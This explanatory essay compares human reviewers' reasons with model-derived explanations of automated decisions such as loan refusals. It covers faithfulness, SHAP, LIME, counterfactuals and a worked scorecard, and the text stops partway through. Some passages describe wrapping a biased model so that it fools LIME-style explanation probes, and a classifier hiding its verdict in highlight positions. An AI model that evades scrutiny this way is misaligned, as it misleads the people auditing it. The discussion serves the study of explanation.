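# Human reviewers' reasons and model-derived explanations of automated decisions

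## What a reviewer's reason and a model-derived explanation each describe

When an organisation uses a computer model to help make a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or benefit or suspend an account, the person may receive either of two different kinds of explanation. A reviewer's reason is what a member of staff who checked, approved or reconsidered the case gives, in ordinary language, as the ground for the decision. A model-derived explanation is produced by inspecting the model, running it on altered inputs or, if it is a language model, prompting it for an explanation. Explainable AI, a branch of computer science, develops methods for doing this. Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists were interested in the reasons people give long before this field existed.

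Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because their credit score is below its cut-off, and a loan officer reviews the file and upholds the refusal. When the applicant asks why, the officer says the applicant's income was too low. If the bank used a FICO score, income cannot have lowered it. myFICO's *What's not in my FICO® Scores* lists salary among the things the scores ignore, and FICO, the company that produces them, explains that the scores are based on credit reports, which do not contain verified income. The officer's mistake is natural. In *Does making a high salary automatically mean one is a good credit risk?*, FICO says it constantly hears from customers who cannot believe they have a low score when they earn so much.

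The officer may still have been right that income was a reason for the refusal. Lenders often ask for income separately and weigh it under their own policies, as FICO also points out. If this bank has a minimum income and the applicant fell short of it, income was a reason for the refusal, though not for the score. If the officer saw only a low score and gave income as the likely cause, the answer is wrong about both the refusal and the score. In either case, low income may be a sensible reason not to lend.

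### Terms

The output is what the model returns, in this case the score, and the decision is what the bank does, in this case refusing the loan. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, instead counts the approval or denial of a loan as the system's output. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) keeps the two apart, because getting from a score to a decision usually involves a cut-off and a calculation of costs and profits. For example, a bank may lend to someone with a fairly high chance of default if the interest rate is high enough. An input can therefore change the score a good deal without changing the decision. A missed payment may lower an applicant's score by many points, but if the score would have been below the cut-off anyway,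 the missed payment did not cause the refusal.

An explanation describes what brought an output or decision about, while a justification gives reasons why it is correct, fair or lawful, whatever brought it about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the distinction as one between how a system arrived at its prediction and why anyone should believe that prediction. Justifying a decision, unlike a prediction, involves more than accuracy. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable, and hold that they must make it acceptable to the person who receives it. Usage varies. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, so on that view a justification that omitted what produced the decision would be incomplete.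 The more common view, found in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is that a justification need not describe the actual process.

Explanand justification do differ in practice. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a credit model in which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. That may be an excellent explanation, but it is a poor justification, and it gives the applicant an argument about age discrimination. The loan officer's remark about income, by contrast, could support the refusal without explaining the score.

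A reviewer's reason can also be challenged on different grounds from a model-derived explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that many people consider a very high salary enough to get credit, although heavy debt or an unstable job history may outweigh it. Someone can dispute the officer's reason by showing that the income figure is wrong, or by accepting the figure and pointing to large savings. Neither reply is relevant to whether the score used income.

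An account of a model's output is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached that output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse the two. They warn of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending along with a convincing but false account of how the model made it. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge takes the account for the model's reasoning and acts on it.

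"Your income was too low" is a plausible explanation of the score but an unfaithful one. A faithful explanation can also sound wrong, such as "your score fell because you closed a card you weren't using." Many people at FICO's public events assumed that closing an unused credit card would raise their score. In the company's worked example, a man owes $5,000 against card limits totalling $20,000, or 25%. When he closes one card, his limits fall to $15,000, the percentage rises to 33%, and his score probably suffers.

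Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so an explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong. An applicant with an error in their credit report needs a faithful explanation of the wrong score.

### Three jobs of a reviewer

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine purposes for putting people alongside models, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame and preserving jobs. It notes that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. Three tasks, which may all fall to one employee, directly affect who can explain a decision: approving an output before it takes effect, reconsidering it on appeal, and telling the affected person the reason.

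Approving decisions mostly means catching mistakes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a fraud-detection system, MIDAS, that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, the error rate was 44%, which is still very high but much lower. A reviewer can catch such mistakes while knowing almost nothing about the model. To reject a false accusation, the reviewer has to find out that the claimant was honest, but doesn't need to know what in the data triggered the flag. A signature on an approval is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer could explain the output.

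An appeal leads to a new decision, made by a person, which needs its own explanation. *Can everyday AI be ethical. Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes French rules under which a public authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must allow an administrative appeal, and may not rely on the algorithm alone when it hears the appeal. If the bank did the same, a more senior officer might read the applicant's payslips and bank statements, work out that the repayments would leave too little to live on, and refuse the loan a second time.

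The original refusal rested on a score that drew on the credit report, while the refusal on appeal rested on a senior officer's judgement about income. "Your income was too low" is therefore a fair account of the later decision but false as an account of the earlier one. The senior officer is better placed to explain the refusal on appeal than the colleague who merely approved the score was to explain the original refusal, because the senior officer made the decision. Even so, Phillips and colleagues report from the psychological literature that people are unreliable even about their own reasons. If the officer also gave the score some weight, the score contributed to the refusal on appeal, and a full explanation of that refusal has to include it.

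The difference has practical consequences for the applicant. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded. A letter that gives only the reason from the appeal leaves an error in the credit report uncorrected, and the error will still be there when the applicant applies to another bank.

The employee who gives the applicant a reason may have had no part in either decision. They can pass on the explanation that came with the score. FICO, for instance, gives lenders and consumers the main factors that lowered a score, such as heavy use of available credit. Or the employee can look at the file and suggest a likely reason. Crootof and colleagues would like the person in this role to understand the algorithm's reasons and interpret them for others, and regard anything less as "little more than a post hoc rationalization". They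 add that having a human give reasons could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons are accurate. A wrong guess can also hurt the applicant. Someone told that their income was the problem may look for better-paid work, which won't improve their score, when paying down their card balances would have helped.

### Kinds of model-derived explanation

The ways of getting an account out of a model differ chiefly in what they take as evidence.

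Some models are simple enough that a trained person can explain a decision from the model's own rules or formula. They can follow an applicant's figures through a small decision tree, or through a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and converts the weighted total into a probability.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the output. SHAP, a widely used method that borrows from game theory, treats the inputs as players in a team and divides the output among them according to how it changes when different combinations of inputs take their actual or default values. LIME, another widely used method, runs the model on cases similar to the one being explained and fits a simpler model to the outputs. Both methods use the model's behaviour on altered inputs as evidence. When the inputs are words or parts of an image, the result is often shown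 as highlighting, known as a saliency map.

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In its example, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. The evidence is again the model's behaviour when some inputs are changed and the others are held constant, so nobody needs to look inside the model or disclose how it works.

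A self-explanation is the reason that a language model generates for its own output. The evidence is more text from the same model. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), self-explanations are appealing because they are easy to get and often seem convincing.

Researchers can also trace a network's internal computation by intervening on its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. In one common procedure, they disrupt the activations, then restore the original values in one part of the network at a time to see where doing so brings back the right answer.

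Whether to use an attribution or a counterfactual depends on the question. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show an attribution for a borrower in which the size of the loan added roughly 2.5% to the estimated probability of default. This helps explain the prediction, but an applicant cannot tell from it whether the lender would have approved a smaller loan, or a smaller loan combined with a higher income. A counterfactual answers that directly, but there may be several. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of an applicant who would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings, and who would also have qualified with a job that paid $500 more a week. The lender cannot know in advance which change the applicant would find easier.

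Counterfactuals also show what was wrong with the loan officer's answer. If a score does not use income as an input, a higher income could not have made it pass. A higher income might still have changed the bank's decision, if the bank applies an income rule of its own.

### Model-derived does not mean faithful

An explanation derived from a model can be inaccurate, as a reviewer's reason can. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any such explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it will differ from that reasoning for some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. They also question whether supposedly readable models provide faithful explanations. For example, some researchers had treated attention weights, numbers inside a language model that seem to show which words it relied on, as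 a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

Someone can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack on methods such as LIME, which send a model slightly altered inputs and observe its outputs. The attacker wraps a biased model in a second layer that recognises these inputs and handles them differently from real applications. The explanation then describes how the system handles the altered inputs, not the biased treatment that real applicants get.

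A model that writes fluently will write fluent self-explanations, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these can persuade people and still miss the computations that produced the answer. But in experiments in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), self-explanations helped people predict how a model would answer altered questions. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) also found, in a small sample, that more plausible explanations tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness based on interventions inside the model. Plausibility may therefore be some evidence of faithfulness, but it is not enough to justify a refusal.

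An explanation can mislead even when it is faithful by construction. In some text classifiers, one component highlights words and a second receives only those words and gives the verdict, so the verdict provably depends only on the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the first component could determine the verdict itself and encode it in its choice of highlights, for example by highlighting words near the beginning of a text for one answer and near the end for the other. To test this possibility, they trained a separate program to predict the verdict from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, where chance would give 50%, it predicted one system's verdicts correctly 69% of the time. This does not prove that the system used such a code, but it leaves readers with no assurance that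 the highlighted words mattered for their meaning.

A reviewer may see several of these accounts on one screen, next to the bank's lending rules. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit-decision support software, separates the model's probability and SHAP figures, the policy evidence, and the written summary that combines them, so that nobody mistakes the summary for part of the model's output or the policy. With that layout, the loan officer could at least have seen whether "income" came from the score, the lending rules or neither.

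## When a person who understands a model can explain its output

A loan officer who knows how the bank's scoring model works can often explain a score better than a colleague who knows only about lending. How much better depends on what the officer knows about the model and what the applicant wants to know, since someone who asks "why?" may want any of several kinds of reason. Philosophers have mostly studied these as reasons for what people do, but the distinctions are also useful when a person explains a machine's output.

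### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and explanatory reasons, which explain why the action happened. One fact can be more than one kind of reason. If a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce child obesity, the effect on obesity both favours the tax and motivates the minister. If she instead introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, the effect on obesity still favours the tax but doesn't motivate her.

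Motivating and explanatory reasons differ when someone acts on a false belief. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. The explanatory reason is his belief that she was unfaithful, since an infidelity that never happened can't explain the killing.

A person can also have a good reason for doing something but do it for another reason. Someone might vacuum early in the morning because there will be no time later, while knowing that the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Either reason would make sense of the vacuuming, but only the first brought it about. This possibility was central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument, in a 1963 paper, that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. Davidson also held that such reasons are mental states, which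 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a minority view today, but the distinction between the two reasons doesn't depend on that view.

"Your income was too low" could be any of the three. Low income may be a reason to refuse the loan. It may have motivated the officer to uphold the refusal. Or the officer may mean that it lowered the score, which is a claim about the model and needs evidence about the model.

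A scoring model has no motivating reasons in the ordinary sense, since it doesn't weigh considerations and act on them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, suggest that the nearest equivalent is whatever causally connects the model's inputs to its prediction, though they worry that the comparison makes the algorithm sound too human. An applicant may want more than this causal account. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people's purposes in seeking explanations often require information about reasons, which may be impossible to get from an automated system. A reviewer can easily supply a sensible reason of their own instead.

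Babic and Cohen illustrate the danger with an imaginary parole hearing. A judge refuses parole, and the defendant asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The defendant hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But the successful prisoners might also have had excellent behaviour records, or have volunteered for the same clean-up scheme. The clerk's reason would favour refusing parole and fits the record, but the clerk has no evidence that the judge acted on it.

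### Conditions for a genuine explanation

A reviewer can explain an output only if the factor they name was present and made a difference to that output. They must also name it because of what they know about the model, not because it would have influenced their own decision. The first two conditions determine whether the explanation is true, and the third determines whether the reviewer had grounds for giving it.

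A factor is present if it was in the data that the model received. If the model did not receive the applicant's income, low income is not present, however little the applicant earns. The data can also be wrong, as when a credit report shows a missed payment for an applicant who has always paid on time. It would be false to tell this applicant "you missed a payment", but "your report shows a missed payment" is true and may explain the score, just as Othello's false belief explains why he killed Desdemona.

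Deciding whether a factor made a difference can be harder. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that divides each applicant's score on the LSAT entrance test (maximum 180) by 100, adds half their undergraduate grade average (maximum 4.0), and admits everyone whose total exceeds 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 160 and a grade average of 3.6 gets 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4, so the school rejects her. With a test score of 171, her total would have been 3.51 and the school would have admitted her, so her test score made a difference. Her grades also made a difference, because an average of 3.9 would have been enough too.

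Babic and Cohen also consider adding minimums of 164 for the test and 3.7 for grades. An applicant with a test score of 160 and grades of 3.5 would then be rejected even if he had a perfect result in one of them, because the other would still be below its minimum. Both still mattered to his rejection, so the reviewer has to try changing them together. A test score of 164 and grades of 3.8 come to 3.54, which is enough, and undoing either change brings back the rejection. A factor therefore makes a difference if changing it is one of a set of changes that together reverse the output and are each needed to do so. For this applicant, the right explanation mentions both his test score and his grades.

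The third condition rules out lucky guesses. An officer who knows that heavy card debt would worry any lender might tell an applicant that it lowered the score, and happen to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone leaving for an appointment gets the right time from a stopped clock by luck. One way to detect this kind of luck is to ask whether the officer would still have blamed card debt if the model had used a different factor. If so, the officer is not reporting on the model.

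Philosophers disagree about a subtler kind of luck. A man drives through countryside full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. Many philosophers hold that he doesn't know it is a barn, but Dustin Locke has argued that he can still be guided by the fact that it is one. A reviewer could be in a similar position. Suppose a bank runs five scoring models, and an officer has learned one of them thoroughly without realising the others exist. If a file happens to go through the familiar model, the officer's explanation will be correct and based on real understanding, but the officer would have given the same explanation if the file had gone through another model. Whether or not this counts as knowledge, the bank can remove the luck by recording which model produced each score. It should also record the version, because Babic and Cohen note that the boundary between admission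 and rejection moves when a school updates its model with new applicants.

### Four grades of understanding

At most, a reviewer can run the model by hand. An admissions officer at the imaginary law school can work out the result from an applicant's two figures. The officer can then say which factors counted, by how much, and what would have changed the outcome: "Your total was 3.4 and you needed more than 3.5. With the same grades, a test score of 171 would have been enough." This assumes that the officer did the sum for this applicant, since an officer who could have done it but only glanced at the file would be guessing.

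Babic and Cohen treat this kind of simplicity as a matter of degree. The weights in a logistic regression add up on a scale of log odds, so a reviewer needs some statistics to turn the total into a probability. A rule with 10,000 inputs would be of little use to an applicant even if each step were easy to follow. Simple models can also be less accurate. Babic and Cohen fitted two models to invented data on 150 law school applicants. The one with a straight boundary between admission and rejection misclassified nine applicants, while the other, a small neural network that could draw a curved boundary, misclassified six. Because the data were invented, the comparison doesn't show how often simple models are less accurate.

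The admissions officer can run the model by hand and explain the rejection without knowing whether test scores predict success at law school, or whether the school was right to use them.

A reviewer may instead know how the model's developers designed and trained it, but be unable to follow a single applicant through it. Even the small network passes its two inputs through more than a dozen intermediate units, and Babic and Cohen say it would be hard to describe how large a role either input played. This reviewer can make mostly general or negative statements about one output. For example, the reviewer can correct the loan officer's mistake by saying "The model doesn't receive your income", which is true of every output. The reviewer couldn't justify saying "Nothing related to your income affected your score", because other inputs may vary with income.

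Someone who knows a system's design can explain a particular output if they also have a record of the case. For example, the design of the stability-control software was one of the main causes of the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, which killed 189 people. The software relied heavily on one sensor to determine the aircraft's angle. The sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down. An engineer could have known from the design that a faulty sensor might cause this, and an investigator could use the sensor data from the flight to confirm that it had.

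Other reviewers know a model only from experience. Someone who has seen thousands of scores may be good at guessing the next one but still be wrong about the reasons for it. Suppose a model predicts reoffending, and age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. A reviewer might learn to predict the scores from people's age when the model uses ethnicity. Most of the reviewer's predictions would be right, but the explanation "his score was high because of his age" would be false. The mistake would become obvious only with people who didn't fit the usual pattern of age and ethnicity.

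Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar argument about the reverse situation, in which a language model accounts for people's decisions. Wang argues that predicting a decision and giving a plausible rationale for it don't establish that the model has explained it. For example, a language model may predict how people choose between gambles and attribute their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But the same choices might come from a general dislike of risk, from comparing average payoffs, or from attention to whichever outcome stands out. A system that predicted the choices in some other way, and then wrote a suitable psychological story about each one, would match the model in both prediction and plausibility.

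To rule this out, Wang wants researchers to use tests that such a system would fail. If the explanation is loss aversion, they could change the reference point that separates gains from losses, or use pairs of gambles on which loss aversion and a general dislike of risk lead to different choices. Wang also wants them to say exactly what they are trying to explain, and to limit their conclusions to the tasks and people they studied. Wang's position paper reports no new experiment, and it leaves open the possibility that language models might explain some decisions.

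The same standard applies to an experienced reviewer, who may also predict outputs well and talk fluently about them even though the talk has no connection to the model. Such a reviewer can properly say "applications like yours usually score low". They can say more if they have changed the inputs and run the model again. Babic and Cohen point out that a rejected applicant with access to the law school's network could enter different test scores to find out how much better she needed to do. A reviewer could do the same for her and truthfully tell her what would have changed the output, without knowing how the network combines the figures.

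A reviewer who knows a great deal about lending but nothing about the model can still say that low income is a good reason for caution, and suggest factors worth checking. But they can't conclude from the model's accuracy that it uses what causes people to default, because a model can be accurate by using something that is only correlated with the cause.

Knowledge of the subject is more useful for explaining a colleague's decision than a model's. If the clerk in the parole story noticed that everyone who got parole was wearing a blue T-shirt, nobody would take that for the explanation, because we know roughly how judges think. We can't dismiss a similar pattern so easily with a machine-learning model, which may well use it if it correlated with the right answer in the training data.

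### Computed explanations can fail too

Babic and Cohen mainly criticize software such as LIME and SHAP, rather than the reviewer. They object that this software constructs an explanation after the output, using a different model from the one that produced the output. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", but add that they don't mean to treat the algorithms as persons.

LIME chooses the second model, g, to make the following sum as small as possible:

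L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x is the case to explain, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near x. To calculate it, LIME creates altered versions of the case, runs both models on each version z, and adds up the squared differences between their outputs:

L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The weight πₓ(z) is larger for versions closer to the original case, and z′ is a simplified description of z, such as a list of which words are present. Someone has to choose what counts as close, how heavily to penalise complexity and what kinds of simple model to allow. Different choices can give different explanations of the same output.

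The second model can't match the original everywhere, or it could replace it. In the law school example, a straight line imitates the network's curved boundary well for applicants with test scores around 165 and grades around 3.6. But it would badly mislead an applicant with a test score of 175, because it suggests that grades of about 3.0 are enough when the network requires about 3.4. The school could use a different line for her, but then its explanations may conflict. If it rejects two applicants, the line that explains each rejection may imply that the school should have admitted the other applicant. If the two compare their explanations, they will realise that the school didn't use either line to decide. Babic and Cohen liken this to the clerk, who also searched for a pattern that fitted the result.

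The clerk had only a morning's decisions to go on, and couldn't ask the judge to decide the case again with a diploma added to the file. LIME, by contrast, can do roughly that with a model. Babic and Cohen's claim that an explanation algorithm cannot distinguish the diploma story from the T-shirt story is true of an algorithm that only looks for patterns in past decisions. But if a program can rerun the model, changing the shirt colour will make no difference unless the model uses shirt colour. If the model does use it, the reviewer needs to know.

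Anyone with access to the model can also check a computed explanation. For example, to check the line at a test score of 175, they can enter grades of 3.0 and see that the network still rejects the applicant. They can check a reviewer's claim the same way if it names an input. Whether someone has checked an explanation therefore matters more than whether a person or a program produced it. An applicant without access to the model depends on someone else to check.

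Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to understand without a second model to explain them. They don't want the law to require such models everywhere, because this could hold back innovation and make some systems less accurate. But they tentatively support banning opaque models in some areas where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

### Are people any more transparent?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) questions whether it is reasonable to ask so much of machines. It argues that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Human decision-makers rely on hunches they can't put into words, and psychologists have found that they often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. We don't expect them to describe what went on in their brains. We accept practical reasons, which refer to what the person believed and wanted, and on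 this view the same sort of explanation should be enough for a machine.

Even if this is right, it doesn't help a reviewer who explains a model's output. People may have limited insight into their own decisions, but a loan officer explaining a model's score has no such insight, because the officer didn't produce the score.

There are also good arguments for expecting more of machines. If a decision has serious consequences, we have a reason to make it as transparent as we reasonably can, and we can often do more with a machine than with a person. Engineers can inspect and change the design of aircraft software, but nobody can yet do the same with a pilot's brain. If we explained the crash of Flight 610 by saying that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down, we would leave out its reliance on one sensor, which is what the engineers needed to fix.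 We do sometimes explain human behaviour by its underlying mechanism. When a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities involuntarily, the disorder is the explanation, and it would be a mistake to look for the person's reasons. But no such explanation is available for most human decisions.

Some models may have nothing that corresponds to a practical reason. An image classifier could depend on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. It might identify dogs accurately, yet nobody would have grounds to say that it "believes" dogs have four legs. A reviewer who said that it recognised a dog by its legs would be describing how people recognise dogs, not how the classifier does.

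Babic and Cohen add the moral argument that it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. Judges can't always tell what really led to their decisions, so appeal courts take a trial judge's stated reasons at face value and ask whether they are legitimate. People can find out exactly what determined the output of a simple enough model, so it is reasonable to demand that they do. Making the same demand about an opaque model amounts to asking the organisation to use a different one.

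### Can a reviewer's reasons bind a model?

Human reasons have another advantage, which is that giving a reason can influence a person's later decisions. Suppose a recruiter rejects one applicant for lack of work experience, and the same afternoon shortlists another who has none. Colleagues will complain that the recruiter is being inconsistent, rather than simply conclude that experience matters to the recruiter only sometimes. Giving a reason commits a person to acting on it in future, and the prospect of criticism encourages them to do so. Some philosophers call this mindshaping. Even if lack of experience wasn't the real cause of the first rejection, it may become a cause of later ones. Experiments offer some support for this, as people whom researchers had tricked into defending a choice they never made often made that choice later.

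In another of Babic and Cohen's examples, a navy pilot, Goose, flies behind another, Maverick, and has to anticipate when Maverick will slow down. Maverick slows down because of thick cloud, but says he did it because the gap between them had grown too large. The next time the cloud thickens, Maverick slows down, Goose doesn't, and they may crash. Babic and Cohen conclude that Goose needs to know the real reason. But Maverick could also prevent the crash by acting on the reason he gave, so that from then on he slows down when the gap is too large and not when there is cloud.

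It is less clear how often people keep to their stated reasons. Accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare, but this is weak evidence that people are usually consistent, because others may not see enough cases to notice. Babic and Cohen imagine a racist judge who justifies harsh sentences for Black defendants by their lack of remorse, and never uses that reason against white defendants. Each sentence looks defensible on its own, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares many of them.

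A loan officer's reasons can bind the officer in later cases. If the officer upholds one refusal because of low income, colleagues can expect similar treatment for the next applicant who earns the same, and can object if it doesn't happen. But the officer's reasons don't affect the model's score. A model that doesn't receive income as an input will produce the same scores however often the officer cites income. LIME has the same limitation, since it describes a model without changing it.

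Someone would have to change the system to make the officer's reason true. The bank could introduce a minimum income. Or its developers could add income to the model and retrain it, to make the reason true of the score as well. They would then have to check how much the model relies on income, because a model may make little use of an input it receives. Either way, the new explanation would apply only to later applicants, and people the bank had already refused would still need an explanation of the old system.

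Language models are a partial exception, because the text a model has generated affects what it generates next. Once it has given low income as a reason, it may keep using that reason for the rest of the conversation. But if the bank starts a new conversation for the next applicant, the earlier reason will have no effect unless someone includes it in the prompt.

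## Testing an account against the model

We test an account of a model's output the same way whether a loan officer or a program gave the account. We turn it into a claim about the model's inputs, change those inputs in a copy of the file, and run the model again to see whether the output changes as the claim implies.

An account has to be interpreted before it can be tested. "Your income was too low" might mean that a higher income would have reversed the refusal, that an income this low would have led to refusal however good the rest of the application was, or that income lowered the applicant's score more than anything else did. One of these can be true while another is false. Highlighted words are just as ambiguous, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that nobody can judge whether an explanation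 is faithful without first settling what it claims. Some reasons, such as an officer's remark that "the overall profile was weak", are too vague to test, because no change to any particular input could show that they were wrong.

The altered file also has to describe a possible applicant. Credit reports often contain a card balance, a credit limit and the utilisation, which is the percentage of the limit in use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats these three as a single block because the first two determine the third. If a tester cuts the utilisation from 80% to 20% but leaves a balance of $4,000 on a limit of $5,000, the model receives a file that no applicant could have. The model's output for that file may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

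### A worked scorecard

Suppose a bank adds up points for four factors and refuses anyone whose total is below 205. One applicant gets 20 points for length of residence, 40 for card balances, 50 for recent inquiries (applications for credit that appear on a credit report) and 60 for years in the job. The total is 170, so the bank refuses the loan. To find the reasons, it compares the applicant's points with the averages for applicants who scored just above 205.

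| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Card balances | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Recent inquiries | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Years in the job | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Total | 170 | 210 | 40 |

The applicant is 2 points ahead on years in the job and behind on everything else. Length of residence is the main reason for the low score, followed by card balances.

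These gaps are also the Shapley values on which SHAP is based. To calculate them, we start from a baseline, here the averages that total 210, and switch the factors one at a time to the applicant's points. We note how far each switch lowers the total, and average the results over all 24 possible orders. For a factor k, out of n factors, this gives

φₖ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

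The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, and v(S) is how far the total falls below 210 when only the factors in S have the applicant's points. In this scorecard, switching length of residence lowers the total by 25 whichever factors we have already switched, so the second bracket is always 25. The weights in the first bracket add up to 1, so the Shapley value is also 25. The same reasoning gives 15, 2 and −2 for the other factors.

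Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, show in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that when a model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, each factor's share is its own gap. A reviewer who has the right averages will therefore get the same answer by hand as the software does.

We can now test some accounts of the refusal. If the loan officer blames low income, we can double the income on the file, and the total will still be 170 because the scorecard doesn't use income. The officer's account of the score is therefore false however we interpret it. If the officer blames length of residence, we can raise the points for it to 45. The total rises by 25 to 195, as the table implies, but the applicant still fails. Raising the points for card balances to 55 as well brings the total to 210, and the applicant passes.

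This applicant lost more points on length of residence than on anything else, but the bank would still have refused the loan if the applicant had matched successful applicants on residence alone. Raising card balances alone wouldn't have been enough either, since the total would have been 185. A good explanation of the refusal therefore mentions both length of residence and card balances.

### The choice of comparison

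The bank could instead compare the applicant with the average of everyone who applied. Suppose these averages are 30 for length of residence, 60 for card balances, 49 for inquiries and 55 for years in the job. The applicant is now 10 points behind on residence and 20 behind on balances, and slightly ahead on the other two. Card balances have replaced length of residence as the main reason, although the applicant and the scorecard have not changed.

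Both calculations are correct, and US credit rules permit either comparison. But the averages for all applicants add up to only 194, which is a fail. If we raise this applicant's residence and balances to those averages, the total is 200 and the bank still refuses. The comparison explains why the applicant scored lower than most people, but not why the bank refused. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison close to the pass mark, because a refused applicant needs to know where the application fell short.

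A lender that uses software to explain a decision must still choose what to compare the applicant with. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use the maximum value of each factor, or something close to it. The researchers consider a typical value, such as the median, more reasonable, and also discuss using the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed. If a lender uses the maximum, the main reason will be the factor on which the applicant could have gained the most points, even if few successful applicants get those points.

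Even among people near the pass mark, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a low score. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of their available credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the missed payments were the largest reason for the low score. When they narrowed the sample to those with more similar payment histories, who were using 27% of their credit on average, heavy use of credit became the largest reason. A bank that picks its comparison after seeing the results can therefore, within limits, pick the reason it gives. It can avoid this by fixing the comparison in advance and telling applicants what it is.

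Interactions between factors cause a further difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley calculation credits the history and the utilisation with 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons would mention missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

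Changing one factor at a time would reveal this problem, but it can make factors seem irrelevant when the decision changes only if they change together, as with the law school's two minimums.

None of these comparisons show whether the bank is right to care about a factor. To test that, Sudjianto and Burakov measure how much the factor adds to what the rest of the file already shows about the risk of default. Suppose that 10% of applicants with otherwise identical files default, but 20% do once we also know this applicant's card use. The odds of default rise from 0.10/0.90 to 0.20/0.80, which is 2.25 times as high, and the measure is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. If the file already shows missed payments and many inquiries, heavy card use may add little information about default, even though the model takes off a lot of points for it. "You use too much of your available credit"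 would then faithfully explain the score but only weakly justify the refusal.

### Removing the cited inputs, or keeping only them

With text, a tester can delete words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, proposed two measures based on this idea. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its answer after reading the whole text x, and let r be the words that an explanation cites. Then

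comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

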